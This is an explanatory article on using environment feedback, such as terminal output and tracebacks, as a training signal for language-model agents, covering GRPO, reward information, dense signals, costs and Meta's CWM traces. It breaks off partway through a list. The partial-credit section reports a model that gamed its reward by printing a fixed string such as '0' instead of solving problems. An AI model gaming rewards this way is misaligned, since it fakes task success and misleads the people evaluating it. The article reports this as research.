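# Environment feedback as a training signal for language-model agents

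## How are language-model agents trained, and what happens to the environment's replies?

A language-model agent is a large language model connected to software that executes the commands the model writes, such as shell commands, database queries or web searches. This software is the agent's environment, and it may be a terminal, a code sandbox, a search tool or a text game. The environment returns the resulting text to the model, which then writes its next command.

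Every command an agent runs produces some text in reply, such as program output, an error message or the contents of a file. Most training methods use these replies only as context for the agent's next step, and the agent learns from either recordings of good behaviour or a pass-or-fail mark at the end of the task. Using environment feedback as a training signal means that the agent learns from the replies as well.

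### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a tool call or a final message, which ends the cycle. If the model calls a tool, the harness runs it, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. Because the harness normally only adds text at the end, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, and the model sees the whole history until it approaches the maximum length the model can process at once.

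The text in this history is divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model writes action tokens, which make up its reasoning, commands and tool calls. After an action, the environment returns text called an observation, which is made up of observation tokens. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, with its actions and observations in order.

Training also needs a judgement of how the attempt went. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research, uses a typical setup to train terminal agents. Each task runs in a Docker container, which acts as a small, isolated computer. The agent has up to 16 turns, and after each command it receives the printed output, any error text and the exit code, a number showing whether the command succeeded. At the end, a set of unit tests, called the verifier, checks the result. The whole rollout receives a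 single number, the outcome reward, which is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they do not.

Suppose an agent has to repair a short Python script, `report.py`, which should read `sales.csv` and print the total sales for each month. The harness allows three turns. In the first turn, the agent runs the script. It crashes, and Python prints a traceback (an error report) ending in `KeyError: 'date'`, because the script looks up a column called `date` that the table doesn't have. In the second turn, the agent prints the first line of the CSV file and gets the column names, `order_date,region,amount`. In the third, it edits line 4 of the script to use `order_date`, and the edit goes through without a message. Line 5 also uses `date`, but the agent has no turn left to rerun the script and find this out. The unit tests fail, and the rollout scores 0.

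### Cross-entropy, fine-tuning and the loss mask

At each position in a text, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Cross-entropy compares these probabilities with the token that actually came. The cost of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a token at 0.9 costs about 0.11 and a token at 0.01 costs about 4.6. Training adjusts the model's weights in the direction that lowers the average cost, or loss:

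$$L(\theta) = -\,\frac{\sum_t m_t \,\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\sum_t m_t}$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. The factor $m_t$ is 1 for tokens included in the loss and 0 for the rest, and the sequence of these values is called the loss mask. A token with $m_t = 0$ is still part of the context for every later token, but how well the model predicts it does not affect the loss.

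The mask is simple in software. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* manual page describes a label, −100, that removes a position from the loss. The training library verl keeps a list, which its *Agent Loop* page documents as 1 for a token the model generated and 0 for a token from a tool's response.

Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, applies this loss to recorded text. For agents, the recordings are trajectories, often from a stronger model, and training makes the recorded actions more probable in the situations where they occurred. In *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026) used SFT on terminal trajectories to raise a 32-billion-parameter model's score from 3.4% to 27.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. SFT supplies a target for every action token, but someone has to produce the recordings first. One of Shrivastava and colleagues'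 starting models had been trained on about 15,000 demonstrations by another model, GLM-4.6.

The Hugging Face tool has a setting that restricts the loss to the model's own messages. Over the CSV rollout, a mask of that kind looks like this:

| Part of the rollout | Source | Kind of token | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction to repair `report.py` | task | prompt | 0 |
| Reasoning, then `python report.py` | model | action | 1 |
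| Traceback ending in `KeyError: 'date'`, exit code 1 | terminal | observation | 0 |
| Reasoning, then `head -1 sales.csv` | model | action | 1 |
| `order_date,region,amount`, exit code 0 | terminal | observation | 0 |
| Reasoning, then the edit to line 4 | model | action | 1 |
| No output, exit code 0 | terminal | observation | 0 |

### Reinforcement learning with GRPO

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the tasks itself instead of learning from recordings. The verifier scores the attempts (rollouts), and the update makes actions from better attempts more likely and actions from worse ones less likely. This is called on-policy learning when the rollouts come from the current model.

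An update needs some idea of what counts as better. An older method, PPO, trains a second model, usually of comparable size, to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper substitute called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO: let the model try the same task several times and compare the attempts with one another. If $G$ rollouts of one task receive the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

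$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

that is, its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every action token in rollout $i$ receives this same number as its weight. A positive weight pushes the token's probability up and a negative weight pushes it down. GRPO also compares each token's new probability with its probability when the model wrote it, and clips that ratio so that a single update cannot profit from moving the model very far.

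If the agent tries the CSV task 16 times, the group size in the Microsoft experiments, and succeeds twice, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. Each successful rollout gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each failed one about −0.38. In the failed rollout from the table, all three actions get the same weight of −0.38, so GRPO discourages printing the column names, a sensible step, exactly as much as the incomplete edit. If all 16 attempts had failed, every reward would equal the mean, every advantage would be 0, and the model would learn nothing from the group.

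The observations get no weight in either case. The documentation for the training library rLLM, *RL Algorithms for Agents*, calls its variant "GRPO with Observation Masking". Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) gives the same rule for rollouts with tool calls, where the update is computed from the tokens the model produced, not from the tool's response. Wolfe's 2026 overview of the field, *Agentic World Models*, describes the practice as a common implementation choice. The main reason for it is that the model did not write the observation tokens.

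The trainer computes probabilities at every position in the rollout, including those inside the traceback. The model might have given `'date'` a probability of 0.02 or 0.95 after the word `KeyError`. In either case, the mask multiplies the loss at that position by zero, so the traceback line contributes nothing to the update, however well the model predicted it.

The traceback can still be useful in training because it is part of the context for the agent's later actions. If one of the two successful attempts met the same error and then corrected both lines, GRPO makes that response to the error more probable. The agent can therefore learn how to act after a traceback, but standard training does not train it to predict which traceback will result from running this script on this file.

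### The test beds

Six environments recur in the experiments on this question. They differ a good deal in what they send back.

- Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 hand-written tasks such as compiling code or configuring a system. Each comes with an instruction, a Docker container, a test suite and a reference solution, as Pi and colleagues explain.
- *ALFWorld*, by Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), turns household chores into text games of six types, for example heating an object and putting it in its place. A command that fails gets the reply "Nothing happens".
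- *ScienceWorld*, by Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022), sets 30 tasks from elementary-school science in a text world with simulated heat, electrical circuits and living things. The score runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the agent reaches subgoals.
- *WebShop*, by Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written shopping requests. At the purchase the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 for how well the product fits the request.
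- *τ-bench*, by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), puts the agent in customer service for a shop or an airline, with database tools and a customer whom another language model plays. The reward is 1 if the final database is correct and the agent has told the customer everything necessary, and otherwise 0.
- AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, among them Gmail, Venmo and Spotify, with the data of about 100 invented users. *ProST* (2025) counts 457 programming interfaces and 750 tasks, which the agent solves by writing code. Later calls often need the output of earlier ones, as *Position* (2026) points out.

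Results on these test beds often appear as pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in $k$ attempts. With $n$ attempts at a task, of which $c$ succeed, the usual estimate for that task is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and the benchmark score is the average over tasks. The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts, drawn at random from the $n$, are all failures. One success in five attempts gives a pass@1 of 0.2 and a pass@3 of 0.6. The more obvious calculation, $1 - (1 - 0.2)^3$, gives only 0.49; *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that it comes out too low on average. The τ-bench team added a stricter measure, pass^k, for the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed, since a customer-service agent that gets a refund right one time in five is not much use.

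Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, had a pass@1 of 4.27% and a pass@5 of 12.36% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in tests by Shrivastava and colleagues, who gave it five attempts at each of the 89 tasks. It succeeded in 19 of 445 attempts, spread over 11 tasks. One more success would raise pass@1 by about 0.2 points, so small differences in these scores need careful interpretation. Larger systems score much higher. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5.5 solved 21 of 36 tasks from the same benchmark. The training experiments mostly use small open models, which start near the bottom of the scale.

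### Hidden state and world models

None of these environments shows the agent everything. Wang and colleagues describe ScienceWorld as a partially observable Markov decision process, which separates the full state of the environment from what the agent observes. An action changes the state, and the agent then receives an observation that reveals only part of the new state. In τ-bench, the state includes the whole database, which the agent can consult only through its tools. In WebShop, the shop never displays the list of product attributes that determine the reward. In a terminal, the state includes every file and running process, and Shrivastava and colleagues call the printed output a "lossy textual projection" of that state.

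The traceback in the CSV task is lossy in this way. It shows that the table has no column called `date`, but not which columns the table does have. Because Python stopped at line 4, the traceback also doesn't show that line 5 will fail too.

A world model predicts how the environment responds to an action. In other branches of machine learning, the term often means a model of the state itself and how it evolves. For language-model agents, as Wolfe observes, it mostly means a model that predicts the next observation from the history so far and the action just taken. The world model can be a separate network, or it can be the agent itself, trained to predict replies as well as to choose commands. In the CSV example, if the agent had printed the column names and read the script before running it, a good world model would have assigned most of its probability to `KeyError: 'date'` before Python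 printed anything.

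## How much does a pass-or-fail reward tell an agent, and what would a denser signal cost?

Information theory measures a piece of news by how unlikely it was. An event with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so the result of a coin toss carries 1 bit and a one-in-a-thousand event about 10. If an agent solves a task with probability $p$, the outcome reward carries on average

$$H(p) = p\,\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\,\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

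bits per rollout. The maximum is 1 bit, at a success rate of 50%. At 10%, a success carries 3.3 bits and a failure only 0.15. Nine rollouts in ten fail, so the average is 0.47 bits. At 2% it is 0.14.

A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit of information per rollout, even though the resulting update can change billions of weights. The trainer gets the direction of the update from the rollout, which the model wrote without knowing whether it would pass. The verifier affects the update only through the number that multiplies this direction. A finer score raises the limit slowly. If the reward is the share of ten unit tests that pass, it has eleven possible values and carries at most 3.5 bits.

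### When the whole group fails

At a 10% success rate, the pass-or-fail rewards for a GRPO group of 16 attempts carry up to 7.5 bits of information in total. But if all 16 attempts fail, the group produces no gradient, so GRPO learns nothing from it. The chance of this is $(1-p)^{16}$, where $p$ is the success rate, or 18.5% at a success rate of 10% and 72% at 2%. Groups in which every attempt succeeds also produce no gradient, but for small models on terminal tasks the problem is groups in which every attempt fails. In the 8-billion-parameter runs of Shrivastava and colleagues, often fewer than 15% of rollouts solved the task.

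These percentages assume that all tasks are equally hard. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which makes all-fail groups much more common. *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B with the standard sequence of SFT and then GRPO, and gave it 16 attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The model succeeded in 12.3% of attempts. If the tasks had been equally hard, it would have failed all 16 attempts on about 12% of them. It actually did so on 76%, or 68 of the 89 tasks. Terminal-Bench is a test set, and the tasks used in GRPO training were easier. Even on those, the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts levelled off near 90%, so roughly one group in ten still gave no gradient.

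Trainers can work around this by choosing easier tasks or sampling more attempts. *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026), an open framework for training agents, uses a method called Balanced Adaptive Rollout to assemble groups of attempts that include both successes and failures. This makes better use of the available rewards, but a task the agent never solves still provides no training signal.

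### How much text comes back

Suppose the model in the CSV task had given `'date'` a probability of 0.02 after the word `KeyError`. That token would then carry 5.6 bits, twelve times as much as the average outcome reward at a 10% success rate. A rollout contains thousands of such tokens, though most are far less surprising.

The terminal output in an average trajectory carries roughly 2,800 bits of information, about 6,000 times the 0.47 bits in the reward. Zhang and colleagues trained on 50,000 recorded terminal trajectories totaling 0.71 billion tokens, about 45% of them observations, so an average trajectory has 14,200 tokens, of which about 6,400 came from the terminal. The cross-entropy on these tokens gives their information content in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). Before any reinforcement learning, the Qwen3 models that Shrivastava and colleagues tested had a cross-entropy between 0.24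 and 0.46 nats per token of terminal output. The estimate of 2,800 bits assumes 0.3 nats per token.

This estimate is an illustration, not a measurement, because its two inputs come from different datasets. The trajectory length comes from recordings of DeepSeek-V3.2, and the cross-entropy comes from rollouts by Qwen3-32B on other tasks. The measured range of cross-entropies would give 2,200 to 4,200 bits, and neither that range nor the mismatch between datasets changes the order of magnitude.

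The more serious difficulty is that an agent may not learn to choose better commands from these 2,800 bits. Some of them come from tokens that no model could learn to predict, such as the time of day in a log file or the random name of a temporary directory. Others are learnable. When training included a loss on terminal output, as in the ECHO method, the cross-entropy fell to 0.07 nats on familiar kinds of task, which would leave about 650 bits per trajectory. But a model can learn to predict the layout of a directory listing without getting better at choosing commands.

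*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) warns that fitting noisy observation tokens can use up training effort without improving the model's grasp of what its actions do. It replaces the usual token loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the token, with $1-p$. The usual loss grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0, while $1-p$ never exceeds 1. It also drops tokens that the model already predicts with confidence.

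### The case that reinforcement learning is short of information

In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information language models get from pre-training and from reinforcement learning. In pre-training, a model learns to predict ordinary text and gets feedback on every token. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a model that has already learned a good deal can guess much of the text, so Ord estimates that it gets about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the model may write more than 10,000 tokens, or a million on the longest tasks, before it receives at most one bit. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning at the frontier provides something like a millionth as much information for the same computation.

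Terminal agents fit this picture. A trajectory of 14,200 tokens that earns 0.47 bits yields one bit per 30,000 tokens.

A simple example shows why the problem is worst for weak models. Suppose a model gives probability $p$ to the correct one-token answer to a question. A teacher who shows the model the answer supplies $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. A grader who only marks the model's guess right or wrong supplies $H(p)$ bits on average, where $H$ is the binary entropy. If $p$ is one in 100,000, the teacher supplies 16.6 bits and the grader about 0.0002. At $p = 0.5$ both supply 1 bit, and above that the grader supplies more. Scaling laws suggest that each tenfold rise in $p$ takes about the same amount of computation. If so, a model trained from scratch spends most of its training in the range where grading supplies almost no information. Updates in that range are also erratic, because most batches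 contain no success and an occasional one contains a single success with a large weight.

Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that actual learning may fall far short of them. Rewards for partial success would raise the limit, though perhaps by only a few useful bits. Ord adds that bits vary in value, from whether the agent completed its task, which is nearly always worth knowing, to the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, which often isn't.

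### Why reinforcement learning works anyway

Reinforcement learning works well, which is awkward for the argument. *Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on automatically generated terminal tasks with only a pass-or-fail reward at the end of each rollout. The model's success rate on held-out tasks of the same kind rose from 10.7% to 53.3%.

The most direct explanation is that the few bits in a reward are all relevant to the task. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. If a model makes $k$ attempts at a problem, the relevant information is $k \cdot H(R)$ bits, where $H(R)$ is the entropy of the reward $R$, and everything else in the attempts is noise. Features that lead to success correlate with high rewards, so their effect builds up over many samples, while the effect of irrelevant features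 averages out. A recorded demonstration has no such label, so SFT has to treat every token in it as equally important, including incidental wording.

If this is right, reinforcement learning should need to change very little in a model. Morris and colleagues tested this by freezing Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and training only a small set of numbers that control fixed changes to its weights. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, training 13 numbers gave 91% accuracy with GRPO and 83% with SFT. With 120 numbers, the scores were 95% and 84%. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers hold 208 bits, while the training run provided up to 90,000 bits of reward (7,500 problems, four attempts at each, three passes through the data). The model therefore needed to store only a tiny part of even this limited signal.

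The size of the improvement is less certain than the gap between the methods. The paper's text gives the untrained model's accuracy as 76%, but its results table gives 88.2%, so the gain from training 13 numbers could be 15 points or about 3. Morris and colleagues also say that Qwen models' pre-training data may have included similar problems.

Their argument does not apply to observations without changes. The noise they describe is in text that the model or a demonstrator wrote, but a traceback depends on what the agent has just done and on facts about the task that the agent may not know. The line `order_date,region,amount` contains the column name that the script needs and two that are irrelevant to this bug, and a loss on observation tokens treats all three the same.

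Another reply is that a success carries much more information than a failure when successes are rare. The 0.47 bits is an average over both outcomes, and a success that happens once in a thousand attempts carries 10 bits. GRPO also gives rarer successes more weight. If a share $p$ of the group succeeds, each success receives an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is 1 when half the group succeeds and 3.9 when one attempt in 16 does. This makes good use of a rare success, but the agent still needs many attempts to find one. With one success in a thousand, the average is about 0.01 bits per rollout. A demonstration from outside avoids this search, which is a large part of its value.

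Reinforcement learning also benefits from starting with a network that has already learned about language, code and shell commands in pre-training. The model can often do the task some of the time already, and a small, precisely aimed change makes it do so regularly. Pre-training with the same resources would spread its effect over thousands of unrelated skills. Laboratories now put so much work into training the model on agent-like text just before reinforcement learning because the success rate must be high enough for rewards to be informative.

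Both sides can be right, because one bit per rollout is enough to sharpen an ability the model nearly has but far too little to teach it something new. Ord similarly guesses that reinforcement learning produces depth on the tasks it trains and much less breadth. The results of Gandhi and colleagues fit this guess, since the model that gained over 42 points on familiar tasks gained only 1.2 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 2.2% to 3.4%. They don't prove it, because Terminal-Bench is also much harder. For agents, extra information should therefore matter most where success is rare, though the number of bits in the observations doesn't determine whether they contain the right kind of information.

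### What other dense signals cost

A dense signal gives feedback at many steps or tokens of a rollout, whereas GRPO applies a single weight to the whole rollout. Researchers can produce dense signals in several ways, most of which require something besides the rollout.

The most obvious way to get a denser signal is to have people mark every step as good or bad. Training on these marks produces a process-reward model, a second model that scores the steps of new rollouts. A language model acting as judge can also supply the marks. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes these approaches as often task-specific and expensive. Sixteen attempts at a single task, with up to 16 turns each, contain up to 256 steps to mark, and the agent produces new ones after each update.

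Manvi and colleagues instead use a value function, a model that estimates, at each point in a rollout, how likely the attempt is to succeed. Each token gets credit if it raises the estimate and blame if it lowers it. The signal is dense, even though it comes only from ordinary outcome rewards collected over many rollouts.

The difficulty is making the estimates accurate. Manvi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics problems. With an ordinary value function as the only source of credit, the model scored 11.5% on AIME 2025, barely above the untrained model's 9.5% and well below GRPO's 19.0%. The score rose to 29.3% when the value function was also given other attempts at the same problem, along with their rewards. This required 32 graded attempts per problem in the value function's training data and enough memory to process them together. The experiment covers one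 small model and no tool use, so it is weak evidence about terminal agents.

A stronger model can supply a denser signal instead. In on-policy distillation, the student carries out the rollout, and the teacher computes what it would have written at each action token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student gets a detailed target at every action token, even in failed rollouts, and in situations it actually reaches. Peng and colleagues found that this matched their outcome-reward method while using less compute on rollouts. However, it requires a stronger teacher that can be run over every rollout. Gandhi and colleagues object that distillation from recorded traces limits the student to the teacher's level. Reinforcement learning afterwards may remove that limit. In the *Orchard* experiments, a 4-billion-parameter browser agent started from the trajectories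 of a 235-billion-parameter teacher and ended up well ahead of it.

Peng and colleagues also tried a process reward based on a rubric, a written list of what good work looks like. It scores how well the agent checks its own work throughout the trajectory. With this reward, a 35-billion-parameter model solved 69.7% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. A rubric gives information even when every attempt fails, but someone has to write it, and each trajectory has to be scored against it.

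| Source of the signal | What it provides | What it needs besides the rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Human step labels | a mark for each step | annotators |
| Process-reward model | a predicted mark for each step | labelled steps and a second model |
| Value function | the change in the estimated chance of success | many graded attempts and a trained estimator |
| Stronger teacher | target probabilities for each action token | a better model, run over every rollout |
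| Rubric | scores for the quality of the work | a written rubric and a way to apply it |
| Observation tokens | the environment's actual reply | nothing |

Only the signal in the last row requires no added label, judge, teacher model or extra rollout, because the rollout already contains it. Using it also adds almost no computation, since the trainer only has to change the loss mask. Self-distillation, in which the model rereads its own rollout with the feedback in view, needs no outside teacher either, but the rereading takes extra computation.

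### What is still on the bill

"Free" describes only the marginal cost. Somebody has already paid for the task, the machine it runs on and the rollout itself.

Task building is the least visible of these costs. Gandhi and colleagues automated it in four stages:

1. A language model writes a task description, together with hidden notes on the exact files and results that the tests will look for.
2. The model writes a container and a test of its starting state. If the test fails, the model sees the error and tries again, for up to three rounds.
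3. The model writes the final tests. These must fail in the starting state, since otherwise an agent could pass by doing nothing.
4. OpenAI's model o3 attempts the task 16 times, and the task survives only if at least one attempt succeeds.

The last stage removed about half of the candidates, leaving 3,255 tasks. Each remaining task therefore required about 32 attempts by a strong model, for a total of over 100,000 before training began. A later project, *SETA* (2026), has released more than 4,500 terminal environments, some of them variants of existing ones.

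Commercial environments cost much more. According to SemiAnalysis, a copy of a website for training browser agents often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* predicts that laboratories will come to prefer a few expensive tasks with informative rewards over many generated ones. Mechanize's business is building such tasks, so it would benefit from that shift.

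Sandboxes, the isolated machines in which the agent's commands run, are cheaper. Peng and colleagues estimated the cost of running 128 of them in parallel for 240 hours. Two commercial services would each charge $7,078, or 23 cents per sandbox per hour. The researchers' own system would cost $3,362 (11 cents) on ordinary rented machines and $673 (2 cents) on spot instances, which are spare capacity that the cloud provider can take back.

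The amount of storage an environment needs depends heavily on its design. The software tasks in SWE-Gym take up 6 terabytes because they need many different installations. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) describes a general-purpose sandbox that uses one shared image of 1.1 gigabytes and lets the agent install what it needs. Each copy uses at most about 200 megabytes of memory. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) reports that a single job on DeepSeek's platform can request up to 32,000 sandboxes at once. Their processors are idle much of the time while the model writes its next command, so many sandboxes can share the same hardware.

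*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that collecting rollouts takes up most of the training time, and that a group of eight attempts multiplies the work by eight. Gandhi and colleagues cut off each environment after five minutes to save time, but their two smaller models still took about two days each on four A100 GPUs.

Five minutes in a sandbox costs less than two cents at the commercial price above. A comment on Redwood Research's blog quotes a guess of $0.10 to $1 for one long rollout on a hard software task, and $10 to $1,000 for all the training on that task. The commenter thinks this guess is too low by a factor of 10 to 100. Both estimates are guesses, but under either one, running the model costs far more than running the sandbox.

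When all 16 attempts in a group fail, GRPO gets no training signal for all of this money, even though the terminal returned a response to every command. A reward also requires a solvable problem and a correct test, and about half of the candidates in *Endless Terminals* failed the solvability check. Predicting the terminal's responses requires only a container that runs, so an agent could in principle practise this in many of the environments that Gandhi and colleagues had to discard.

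## What can running code teach a model beyond pass or fail?

When the agent in the CSV task runs `report.py`, the terminal returns an exit code and a traceback. A trainer who controls the container can get more information from the same program by running the unit tests one at a time or recording the value of every variable at each line. The trainer can use these results as a graded reward, as text in the prompt for another attempt, or as a target for the model to predict.

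| Result of running the program | In the CSV task, before any edit | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler or syntax message | none, because the script is valid Python | a small reward for valid code |
| Exit code | 1, for a crash | a reward for running to the end |
| Printed output | none | a reward for any output, or a target to predict |
| Traceback | `KeyError: 'date'` at line 4 | text for a second attempt, or a target to predict |
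| Results of single tests | all fail | a reward for the share that pass |
| Variables at each line | a row with the keys `order_date`, `region` and `amount` | a target to predict |

The variables include the column names that the traceback leaves out, so a line-by-line record would show the cause of this bug directly.

### Partial credit

*SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives Python programs a reward that rises in stages, because many failed programs crash or print nothing. Code that parses earns 0.2, code that also runs without an error earns 0.4, and code that also prints anything earns 0.6. The last 0.4 depends on the share of tests that pass. The half-repaired `report.py` earns 0.2, since it still crashes at line 5, while a script containing only `print(0)` earns 0.6.

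Models can learn to collect partial reward without solving the problem. *Agnostics* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to write Lua programs, with a reward of 0.2 for a program that ran without an error but gave a wrong answer. Reward from these partial scores grew faster than reward from full solutions. The model's output often introduced a "draft", followed by a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". Its scores on held-out problems fell below those of the comparison model.

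The share of tests passed looks like a safer reward, because a program usually has to solve part of the problem to pass any. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared it with the ordinary reward, which a program gets only if it passes every test. They trained three models on programming-contest problems, with 16 attempts per problem and all other settings equal. They also trained one of the models with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each attempt with the average of the others.

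| Model and method | pass@1, all tests | pass@1, share of tests | pass@16, all tests | pass@16, share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

With GRPO, the first model initially learned faster with partial credit, but this advantage disappeared. By the end, partial credit had not noticeably helped any of the models, and pass@16 was about two points lower with it in every row.

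The partial rewards were dense. Among groups with any difference in reward, 77.5% contained at least three distinct values. To test whether the resulting updates made correct programs more probable, Li and colleagues took 392 tasks on which no attempt in the group had passed every test, and obtained a correct program for each from a stronger model. They then applied one small GRPO update and measured the change in the correct program's probability. The probability hardly changed, because some attempts pushed it up and others pushed it down, and these effects largely cancelled.

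One task studied by Li and colleagues asks for the product of all numbers in a grid except the one in the current cell, modulo 12,345. A brute-force program multiplies all the numbers together and divides by the one in the current cell. It passes 84% of the tests before its numbers grow so large that it runs out of time. Another attempt is closer to a correct solution but contains a logical error and passes fewer tests. Training with partial credit therefore makes the brute-force approach, a dead end, more likely and the near miss less likely. Li and colleagues used a language model to sort failed attempts into near misses and dead ends, and found this conflict in 225 of the 392 tasks (57.4%). That percentage depends on how accurately the model sorted the attempts, which came from one early stage of one training run, so it may not carry over to other settings.

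*Beyond Binary* (2026) gives partial credit by weighting each test according to its difficulty, on the grounds that equal weights don't account for how much tests differ. Li and colleagues tried a similar weighting and got a pass@1 of 40.4%, compared with 40.6% for the all-tests reward. They also got 40.6% when they used partial credit for the first third of training and the all-tests reward after that. On this evidence, partial credit can speed up early training but doesn't raise the model's final performance.

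### Error text for a second attempt

An error message may contain the exact cause of a failure, but a reward reduces it to a number. Early methods mostly used execution to judge finished programs. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (Maimon, Yoran and colleagues, 2026) classifies CodeRL, a 2022 system, as a method that trains a model to verify solutions.

*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gave the feedback text itself back to the model. Llama 3.1 had up to three attempts at a contest problem. After each attempt, the harness ran a few public tests and, if any failed, added the results and error messages to the conversation. A larger private set of tests helped decide the final reward, which was 1 if everything passed and −1 if anything failed. Invalid code lowered the reward by a further 0.2. Unlike a bonus for code that runs, this penalty does not encourage trivial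 programs such as `print(0)`, because a wrong final answer still earns −1.

Training raised the 70-billion-parameter model's solve rate from 27.5% to 40.1% and the 8-billion-parameter model's from 10.5% to 16.0%. Part of the gain came from better first attempts and the rest from using the feedback. On the larger model, three attempts in sequence beat three independent attempts by about one point before training and by about ten after. As a control, Gehring and colleagues replaced the feedback with messages from a faulty solution to an unrelated problem. The trained models then repaired far fewer of their errors, so they had learned to use the messages and weren't simply trying again.

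As in standard training, the error text remained an input throughout and never became a target to predict.

### Traces in Meta's Code World Model

*CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) describes the best-known attempt to train directly on execution results, a 32-billion-parameter language model with public weights called Code World Model (CWM). Ordinary training on code teaches a model what programs look like. The Meta team also wanted CWM to learn what each line does, so they recorded programs as they ran and trained the model to predict the recordings.

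Take a function that adds up sales:

```python
def total(xs):
    t = 0
    for x in xs:
        t += x
    return t
```

For the call `total([4, 3])`, the recording alternates between the local variables, which are the observation, and the next line to run, which is the action:

| Step | New or changed variables | Next line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `xs = [4, 3]` | `def total(xs):` |
| 2 | none | `t = 0` |
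| 3 | `t = 0` | `for x in xs:` |
| 4 | `x = 4` | `t += x` |
| 5 | `t = 4` | `for x in xs:` |
| 6 | `x = 3` | `t += x` |
| 7 | `t = 7` | `for x in xs:` |
| 8 | none | `return t` |
| 9 | the function returns 7 | |

In the training text, each set of variables is a dictionary in which two dots stand for an unchanged value. Step 5 is `{"xs": "..", "t": "4", "x": ".."}`, followed by the line `for x in xs:`. Special markers separate the parts, and the source code comes first, so the model can work out each step from the program.

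If a programmer indented `return t` too far, placing it inside the loop, a unit test would report a wrong answer, 4 instead of 7. The trace would also show where the program goes wrong. It would match the correct trace up to step 4 and differ at step 5, where the next line would be `return t`.

The Meta team traced more than 120 million Python functions, using inputs from another language model and an automatic input generator. They added about 70,000 traces of contest solutions, both right and wrong, and traces from the unit tests of real software projects. A language model also rewrote many traces as ordinary prose, producing 75 million descriptions of standalone functions.

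The second kind of data came from agents working in Docker containers. The team first built more than 35,000 container images in which a project's code and tests would run. A language-model agent set up some of them, while others reused the build instructions that projects already keep on GitHub. An agent running on Llama 3 or Qwen3 then worked on tasks in these containers, using shell commands and file edits. In 45% of the trajectories, the agent had to fix a bug that the team had planted, for instance by swapping two variables or deleting a `return` statement. The team had first checked that these bugs made tests fail. The other trajectories used real issues from GitHub.

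The result was 3 million trajectories from 3,150 projects. The team kept the failed ones because a failed repair still shows how a container responds to commands. The training loss covered the agent's text and a random half of the environment's responses. The team masked the other half because it found the responses repetitive.

CWM's training had four stages:

1. Pre-training on 8 trillion tokens of general text, about 30% of it code.
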